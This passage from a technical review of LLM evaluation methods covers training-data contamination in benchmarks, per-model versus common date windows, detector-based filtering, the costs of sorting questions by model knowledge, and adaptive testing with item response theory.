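| Derivative | The document the question came from | Check the sources, or write questions that combine several |
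| Temporal | The event that settled the answer | Ask about events after the cutoff |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, or generate new questions |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Block outside access and review what the model did |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. A private medical test may still draw on published case reports in the model's training data. Choosing questions by date addresses temporal contamination, and also the first two types if the source documents are new. It doesn't help when the model recognizes a familiar kind of problem or finds the answer online during the test. Acquired contamination can differ from one run to the next, so a benchmark's developers can't rule it out in advance.

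### Seeing a question and knowing a fact

A model can know a fact without having seen the test question about it. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without using the ability being tested. A factual recall test is meant to measure facts learned in training, but a model that already knows an outcome can answer a forecasting question without forecasting.

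Filtering by date and filtering by knowledge therefore keep almost opposite sets of questions. For the hypothetical model that knew the answers to 60 of 100 trivia questions, a date filter would keep only four of those 60.

Training on the questions themselves can still distort a known set. TriviaQA has been public for years, so a model may have memorized some of its questions word for word. It might then pass the six-answer test but fail when the wording changes. Rewording the questions before sorting them would reduce this risk.

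### Scoring each model after its own cutoff

*WorldReasoner* scored each model on the same 120 forecasting questions, minus any that had opened before that model's cutoff. The table shows results without search. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Recorded cutoff | Questions dropped | Accuracy, all 120 | Accuracy, questions kept | Accuracy, questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
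| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 65 | 69.2% | 52.7% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 12 | 67.5% | 66.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 12 | 67.5% | 65.7% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 52 | 65.0% | 54.4% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 52 | 60.0% | 52.9% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 2 | 53.3% | 53.4% | 50% |

GPT-5.4 falls from first place to last. It has only 55 questions left, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so its score is indistinguishable from those of GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models. Each model's filtered score also comes from a different set of questions, so the scores don't give a fair ranking.

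The fall is less certain evidence of memorization than *WorldReasoner* suggests. Most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, and about half had a forecast window of more than 90 days. Many of the questions dropped for GPT-5.4 therefore probably opened before its cutoff but resolved after it. The model can't have memorized those outcomes, though it may have read news that made them easier to predict. Questions that stay open for a long time may also just be easier.

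Scoring Gemini 3 Pro on the same 55 questions would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy also fell on the later questions, those questions would probably be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses control models this way on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems. If a control model's training data extends past the last problem, its score should not drop at another model's cutoff unless the later problems are harder.

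### How much the rankings change

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to estimate probabilities for 208 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. Forty-eight of the questions resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' recorded cutoffs. Douven added 46 more such questions to make a clean set of 94.

The models' rankings on the 208 questions and on the 94 clean ones had a correlation of only 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

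With only 15 models, a rough 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0 to 0.8. Models with similar scores also change order by chance on small question sets. Douven considers 94 questions too few for a stable ranking and recommends at least 200–300. Comparing the full ranking with rankings on random sets of 94 questions would show how much of the reordering is noise.

The models were also poor forecasters. Douven ranked them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and every model did worse than that on both sets. The ranking may therefore reflect the models' overconfidence as much as their ability to predict.

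The comparison between groups of models is more convincing. Douven averaged the forecasts of ten models run in the cloud and, separately, those of five small models run locally.

| Group | Brier score, 208 questions | Brier score, 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five local models | 0.345 | 0.340 |

The local group's score was 35.8% worse than the cloud group's on the full set, but only 8.9% worse on the clean set. The local models did no worse on the clean questions than on the full set, which suggests that the clean questions weren't simply harder, although models that forecast this badly may not be very sensitive to difficulty. On just the 48 clean questions from the original set, the gap was 13.4%. Douven concludes that the questions' type and difficulty don't explain why the gap narrowed, but the 48-question comparison only shows that the 46 added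 questions weren't responsible.

### One window for every model

Douven's clean set is a common window, in which every question comes after the latest cutoff among the models compared. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, use the same design with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They chose it over a separate split for each model so that all the models would face the same questions. One group of questions resolved before the earliest cutoff (April 2024) and the other after the latest (January 2025).

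One study examined whether testers can use old questions by telling models to ignore what they have learned since. The models' average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Li and colleagues also asked for reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning from models trained specifically to reason did not refer to later events, yet those models had a larger remaining gap than the others. The instruction worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, closing 33%.

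Using a common window for all models discards every question between the earliest and latest cutoffs. In the *WorldReasoner* data, filtering separately for each model leaves 525 usable model-question pairs. A common window would leave 55 questions for each of the six models, or 330 pairs. Gemini 3 Pro would lose about half of its 108 clean questions because GPT-5.4 is in the comparison.

Questions excluded because of a model's training cutoff can still help detect leakage. Li and colleagues' best evidence of leakage comes from questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, between the cutoffs of two models. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data may include the outcomes, had a better Brier score on these questions (0.136) than GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier (0.204). On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

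Asking every model about events from the same period also gives newer models an advantage, because their training data ends closer to those events. A tester could correct for this by asking each model about the first six months after its own cutoff, but then the models would answer different questions.

Testers don't need to choose one design before collecting answers. They can score each model on all its clean questions, then rank the models on the clean questions they share. If testers filter only by date, the shared questions are the clean set of the model with the latest cutoff. A comparison of two models can therefore use every question dated after the later of their two cutoffs.

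Contamination can also distort comparisons between ways of using the same model. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested techniques for improving the quality of AI-written code. On HumanEval+, an older and probably contaminated benchmark, almost every technique made the two strongest models' code less likely to be correct, by up to 9.94 percentage points. On problems from programming contests held after every model's cutoff, no technique had a statistically clear effect on correctness.

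### Uncertain cutoffs and too few questions

Both designs depend on recorded cutoffs, which often differ between sources. Douven gives September 2024 for GPT-5.4, while *WorldReasoner* gives August 2025. With Douven's date, *WorldReasoner* would have dropped at most 12 questions for GPT-5.4 instead of 65. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) puts GPT-5.5's cutoff in late 2024, but *ECP-Bench* (2026), a test about promoting entertainment, gives December 2025. This difference matters little for *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* because its questions close in September 2026 or later.

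An error about a cutoff can also undermine a control. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* uses DeepSeek-R1 as a control on the assumption that the model's cutoff falls after April 2025. Li and colleagues give January 2025, and Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Test of Time*, give October 2023, which is also GPT-4o's cutoff. If that date is right for DeepSeek-R1, leakage could make both models' scores drop at the same point, and comparing them would hide the leakage.

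Some differences in reported cutoffs probably come from different definitions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6's cutoff as May 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. Anthropic also publishes what it calls a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which may be the May date. A tester who wants to rule out leakage should use the later date. Even that is approximate, since *OracleProto* (2026) cites earlier research that found a model's effective cutoff can vary by topic and source.

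When a developer doesn't state a cutoff, *Forecast-Dojo* uses the model's release date. This is safe because the released weights can't contain anything published later, but it rules out many questions that the model has never seen. Release dates also wouldn't have worked for *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), because all but one of its models came out after its forecast date. That study uses stated cutoffs for three models and estimates the others.

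Uncontaminated questions are scarce for the newest models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has 23,777 puzzles, including 254 posted in May and June 2026, but only 56 of those are in the set used to test models. These 56 postdate the training data of six of the nine models, but the other three have stated cutoffs in June 2026. A window that works for all nine would have to start in July, which would leave no puzzles until the next quarterly update.

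### Removing questions that a detector flags

When dates are missing, a tester can try to detect which questions a model has seen. Membership inference does this by checking for signs that a text was in the training data, such as the model assigning it an unusually high probability. The tester then removes the flagged questions.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, work out what happens when the detector makes mistakes. Let *α* be the share of questions the model has seen, *m* the share of those that the detector misses, and *f* the share of unseen questions that it wrongly removes. If accuracy is *p* on unseen questions and *q* on seen ones, the expected score after filtering is about

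[(1 − *α*)(1 − *f*)*p* + *αmq*] / [(1 − *α*)(1 − *f*) + *αm*].

The table uses *p* = 50%, *q* = 90% and *f* = 10%, so a perfect detector would give a score of 50%.

| Share of questions seen | No filter | Detector misses 14% | Detector misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| 50% | 70% | 55% | 66% |
| 80% | 82% | 65% | 79% |

Chai and colleagues measured the 14% figure for a strong detector on a model they had contaminated themselves. They correctly conclude that filtering can't eliminate inflation, but a detector this good would still remove most of it if the model had seen half of the questions. They report that other detectors usually miss more.

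The formula assumes that the questions left in each group are typical of that group, which is doubtful. A detector that relies on high probabilities may wrongly flag unseen questions that are easy for the model. Suppose the model has an expected accuracy of 80% on half of 100 unseen questions and 20% on the other half. If the detector removes ten of the easier ones, the expected score falls from 50% to about 47%. Filtering can therefore make a score too low as well as too high.

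Chai and colleagues propose keeping all the questions and slightly altering the model's internal representation of each one, so that its answers move closer to those of a less contaminated model. In one experiment, this reduced a contaminated Llama 3 model's score on leaked TruthfulQA questions from 98.6% to 53.6%, compared with 47.4% for an uncontaminated version. On leaked MMLU questions, the score remained much more inflated, at 74.1% compared with 57.6% for the uncontaminated version. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

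### What a drop after the cutoff shows

Researchers often treat a drop in accuracy on material from after a model's training cutoff as a sign of contamination. Zhang and colleagues found that the drop depends on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did no worse on questions based on papers from after their cutoffs, and averaged 2.2 percentage points better.

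The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. All three models they tested did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, but only by 0.7–2.3 points, which could be noise. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is stronger, because earlier work had found a clear drop on it for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The drop disappeared after a language model rewrote the problems, even though the same solutions still worked.

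Zhang and colleagues warn that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination. They took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of questions written by a language model.

One interpretation is that rewriting hides contamination. Another is that having read a paper doesn't help much with a multi-step problem based on it. In that case, the score isn't inflated, so there is no contamination by Angulo and colleagues' definition. Zhang and colleagues' results can't fully distinguish between the two interpretations.

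Rewriting seems to have less effect when the question asks for a fact. On multiple-choice questions about news events, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was lower for events after its training cutoff, by 7.6 points with the original wording and 5.0 points with the new wording. This would be expected if rewriting stops a model from recognizing a question but leaves its knowledge of the event intact. Rewriting old questions is therefore a poor substitute for asking about new events in tests of facts and forecasting.

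### Whether tailored sets stay clean

Publishing a tailored set can't contaminate the model it was made for, unless the developer trains that model further or the model can search the web during the test. Later models may train on the published questions, so testing those models requires new questions.

How much a leak affects the results of later models depends on how the tester chose the questions. If a new model has learned some answers from a leak, sorting the pool again will move those questions into that model's known set. A published list of failures is more vulnerable, because a developer can train on it and raise the score without fixing the underlying weakness. An adaptive test reuses the same calibrated pool and tends to give strong models many of the same hard questions, so a leak of those questions would most affect comparisons between the best models.

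Fresh questions stop a model from reciting memorized answers. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the questions, so that anyone can make a new set. They expect this to reduce direct, temporal and distributional contamination. But a developer can also use a published procedure to produce training data.

Chai and colleagues ran experiments that show how much this might help. They trained Llama 3 on general data plus a small part of a benchmark, repeating each leaked question three times, and compared it with a version trained on general data alone.

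| Questions in the test | TruthfulQA, no leak | TruthfulQA, leak | MMLU, no leak | MMLU, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | 47.4% | 98.6% | 57.6% | 92.1% |
| Reworded versions of them | 46.7% | 98.1% | 56.5% | 90.1% |
| Other questions from the benchmark | 45.2% | 92.8% | 54.9% | 66.9% |

Training a model on part of TruthfulQA more than doubled its accuracy on the benchmark's unseen questions. The model may have learned which kinds of answer count as correct on the benchmark. The gain on unseen MMLU questions was much smaller, at 12 points, perhaps because MMLU covers many unrelated subjects.

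Keeping part of a question pool secret is therefore an unreliable way to catch a developer who trains on the rest. On TruthfulQA, accuracy on leaked and secret questions would differ by only 6 points, even though the leak had raised both by about 50 points. A second test of the same ability, with questions from different writers and in a different format, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

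## What tailoring costs and saves

Sorting a pool of questions by what a model knows takes more answers than a fixed test because every question needs a label. An adaptive test takes far fewer because it estimates only the model's overall ability.

### The price of sorting

Sorting the 24,001 TriviaQA questions took Simhi and colleagues 144,006 answers from each model, six times as many as a fixed test of the same pool. Testing Llama again on its 15,829 known questions under one new prompt adds only 11% to that total. With the truthful prompts, they found 842 errors on known questions, or one for every 190 answers across both stages.

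Companies that host models charge separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (the answer and any reasoning). In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The same tracker's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists $8 and $40 for the stronger Astra. The table below applies these prices to 144,006 answers, assuming 100 input tokens per request, roughly enough for three short examples and a question.

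| Output per answer | Total output tokens | At Sol's prices | At Astra's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, no reasoning | 0.7 million | $36 | $144 |
| 5 tokens after 1,000 of reasoning | 145 million | $1,476 | $5,904 |
| 5 tokens after 5,000 of reasoning | 721 million | $7,236 | $28,945 |

The reasoning lengths are guesses, and they affect the total cost far more than the other assumptions do. The first row is partly hypothetical because OpenAI's interface rejects requests to turn off Astra's reasoning, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList. That row is a better guide to the cost of a model that answers without reasoning first.

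For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a cost of $8,708 for running that model on ten benchmarks at its highest reasoning setting. The run produced 260 million output tokens. Sorting TriviaQA alone would produce as many tokens if the model used about 1,800 per answer.

Some of these costs are avoidable. TrustList reports that OpenAI charges half price for requests sent as a batch, which suits sorting because no question depends on an earlier answer. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, a $5,904 sort would cost about $450 a year later, though waiting doesn't help someone who needs to test the newest model now.

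A tester who wants only the known set can also stop asking a question after its first wrong answer. For Llama on TriviaQA, this would cut the total by at least 25%, to at most about 107,000 answers. The reduction is much smaller if the tester also wants the unknown set, since each question in that set still needs six wrong answers.

Sorting a random part of the pool saves more. If a model knows 66% of the questions, about 1,500 questions should yield 1,000 known ones, for around 9,000 answers. But at Llama's error rate under the truthful prompts, those 1,000 would include only about 53 questions that the model knows but gets wrong. Simhi and colleagues aimed for 1,000 such errors in their steering and probe experiments, which would have taken nearly 19,000 known questions, more than Llama had in the whole pool. Their method needs so many answers largely because they were studying a rare kind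 of error.

### What an update repeats

New weights can change which questions a model can answer, so the tester has to sort the question pool again. The tester must also refit any probe or steering vector, but can reuse the questions, the reference answers and any corrections to them. A date filter takes much less work to update, since the tester only needs the new cutoff.

Models can be updated often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* dates Fable 5 to 9 June 2026, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) dates version 5.2 to 9 November. Version 5.1 came out between them. Fable 5 and 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and 5.2 costs $8 and $40. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, sorting TriviaQA for all three would cost about $20,700.

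A hosted model may also change while keeping its name. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a short check for this. They asked 16 hosted models 500 chosen questions again and matched the answers to stored ones, which identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A tester could run a similar check before reusing an old sort, although it might miss a small change that affects only a few facts.

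Fixed sets need maintenance too. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised AA-Omniscience in October, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones. Scores from before and after such a revision aren't directly comparable.

### What needs the weights

Sorting requires only an interface that returns text, and so does an adaptive test once someone has calibrated the questions. Two of the three certainty measures in *HACK* also need token probabilities, which an interface may not provide. The third, semantic entropy, is computed from sampled answers.

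Probes and steering use the model's internal activations, so in practice the tester needs the weights. With a closed model, a tester could still collect errors the model makes despite knowing the answer, but couldn't repeat the steering check on those errors.

Even the sorting step may need changes. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model's reasoning is always on, which rules out the original five-token test.

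### How much adaptive tests save

Adaptive testing appears to save a great deal when compared with a full benchmark, but it saves much less when compared with a short random sample.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. Their system, ATLAS, gives a model between 30 and 500 questions, stopping within that range once the estimated standard error of the model's ability falls below a chosen limit. It used 30–89 questions per benchmark, including 41 of the 5,600 in the HellaSwag pool (0.7%).

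The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in estimating accuracy on the whole pool, with the number of questions in brackets. The two ATLAS rows use standard-error limits of 0.1 and 0.3.

| Method | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 4.9 (100) | 2.1 (100) | 2.4 (100) |
| tinyBenchmarks (fixed) | 5.0 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 1.9 (97) |
| metabench, primary version (fixed) | 5.4 (133) | 1.7 (154) | 5.0 (93) |
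| ATLAS, strict limit | 4.8 (70) | 2.3 (48) | 2.0 (41) |
| ATLAS, loose limit | 5.0 (32) | 2.3 (30) | 2.1 (30) |

ATLAS was about as accurate as 100 random questions while using 30–70% fewer. The accuracy of the fixed subsets was less predictable. One was the most accurate method on TruthfulQA, where it used three to five times as many questions as ATLAS, but it did badly on HellaSwag. An error of five points on WinoGrande is too large to distinguish similar models, however few questions the test uses.

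The stopping rule seems to underestimate error somewhat. A standard error of 0.1 should correspond to an average error of about 0.08 in ability, but with that limit ATLAS was off by 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag, measured against the ability estimated from the whole pool. The rule treats the calibrated values as exact, although they contain errors.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models, not the error in individual models' scores. The table gives the rank correlation at the point where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The fixed subset is the one that most reduced uncertainty about earlier models' abilities.

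| Benchmark | Full size | Questions asked | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

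On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had not reached it when the researchers stopped at 3,000. On the other five benchmarks, the fixed subset was never more than 0.05 behind the adaptive test. Because the fixed subset uses the same questions for every model, it makes comparison easier, which seems worth the small loss on a shared leaderboard.

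A rank correlation of 0.90 also leaves room for many ranking errors. With ten models, a test could swap first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, and still score 0.94. That may be good enough to separate safe models from unsafe ones, but not to choose between two close competitors.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested adaptive question selection on eight safety benchmarks (5,255 questions in total) and up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions gave score estimates with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. That is 97–99% fewer questions than those benchmarks contain. At 25 questions, the advantage over random selection shrank to 4–21%. By 50, random questions did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

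For a composite score across all eight, 25 adaptive questions were about as accurate as 55 random ones. The researchers also built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three broad abilities they had identified. Compared with random questions, the fixed tests reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.062 to 0.047 for strictness in refusing requests and from 0.048 to 0.041 for truthfulness. The fixed test for avoiding harm in context barely helped, reducing the error from 0.067 to 0.065.

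Random selection probably catches up because a benchmark has a limited number of highly informative questions. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest this explanation for AIR-Bench, where the adaptive test soon uses up these questions and a larger random sample starts to include them by chance. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful when the tester can ask only a few dozen questions.

### The cost of calibration

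These savings leave out the answers that made the short tests possible. Ling and colleagues write the full cost of testing *K* models as

*C*(build) + *C*(refresh) + the sum of the costs of the *K* runs.

Suppose a tester has to pay for calibration by asking *M* models all *N* questions, and then uses *k* questions per new model. Ignoring later refreshes, the short test breaks even with full testing after

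*K* = *MN* / (*N* − *k*)

new models. Because *k* is small, this is only slightly more than *M*. With 3,000 calibration models and the HellaSwag figures, it comes to 3,022.

ATLAS takes far longer to make up for its calibration when compared with a plain random sample. For a model that gets 80% right, about 255 random questions give an average error of two points without calibration. ATLAS reached that error with 41 questions, which saves about 214 answers per model. At that rate, it would take nearly 80,000 new models to save as many answers as the 16.8 million used for calibration.

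ATLAS used results that a public leaderboard had already collected, so it took little extra work. Calibration answers also give full scores for the models that produced them, so it would be unfair to count all the work of collecting them against the short test. But a tester with a new or private pool has no such results to reuse. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark when it is small or the evaluation is a one-off.

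Calibrating on few models can also be misleading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, chose the 25 questions that best separated the first half, and tested them on the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the questions kept only 28% of the discrimination they had shown on the first half, another case of regression to the mean. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

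The calibrated values become less accurate as models change. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on models released before May 2024. When they tested later models, the error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2–3.4 points to 4.4–4.5. Those later models came from the same leaderboard, so the error could grow more for today's reasoning models. Recalibrating requires full results from some of the new models, which are the most expensive to run at length.

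### Slower rounds and different paths

A tester can send a fixed set to a model all at once, but an adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. The wait hardly matters for trivia, but if each task takes an AI agent two hours, 41 tasks take 82 hours in sequence and two hours in parallel. Sequential tests also make poor use of batch discounts. ATLAS reports running times of 9–76 seconds per model, but these probably don't include waiting for answers, since the researchers worked from stored results.

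Ling and colleagues describe a compromise called TailoredBench, which gives every model the same small set of questions, finds earlier models with similar answers, and then chooses one further batch for the new model. This takes two rounds regardless of the batch size. The shared questions also allow direct comparison between models.

An adaptive test is hard to repeat exactly because one changed answer can change the next question, and hosted models don't always give the same answer twice. ATLAS also chooses at random among the five most informative questions to avoid overusing a few. On average, two models' tests shared only 11–23% of their questions. To see how much the sequence of questions affects the score, testers can run the test several times and report the spread of scores.

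### What testers should publish

Ling and colleagues call for complete logs of adaptive tests and for the same prompts, judges and sampling settings in the short and full versions. Sorting by knowledge needs much the same records. To let someone else check a tailored evaluation, the tester should publish:

- **The pool:** every question and reference answer, including the questions that the filter removed.
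- **The selection rule:** the threshold for knowing and the treatment of mixed results or, for an adaptive test, the calibrated values, starting estimate, stopping rule and random seed.
- **The model version:** its exact identifier, the provider and the dates of the runs.
- **The sampling settings:** the prompts, example questions, temperature, token limit, number of answers and reasoning setting.
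- **The selection answers:** the full text of every answer used to choose questions, so that others can mark them again or apply a different threshold.
- **The scoring answers:** the full text of the answers behind the final score, kept separate from the selection answers and in the order the model gave them.

Publishing the pool makes contamination more likely. A tester who needs to keep it private can release question identifiers and results, and let an outside reviewer see the text. Others can then recalculate the scores, but only the reviewer can check whether the questions and reference answers are sound.

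The stored answers matter more once a model is no longer available. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5.2 only until 9 November 2027, according to TrustList. Until then, an outside team could check a sort by drawing 500 questions at random and collecting six new answers to each. At Fable 5.2's prices, with 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, those 3,000 answers would cost about $123.
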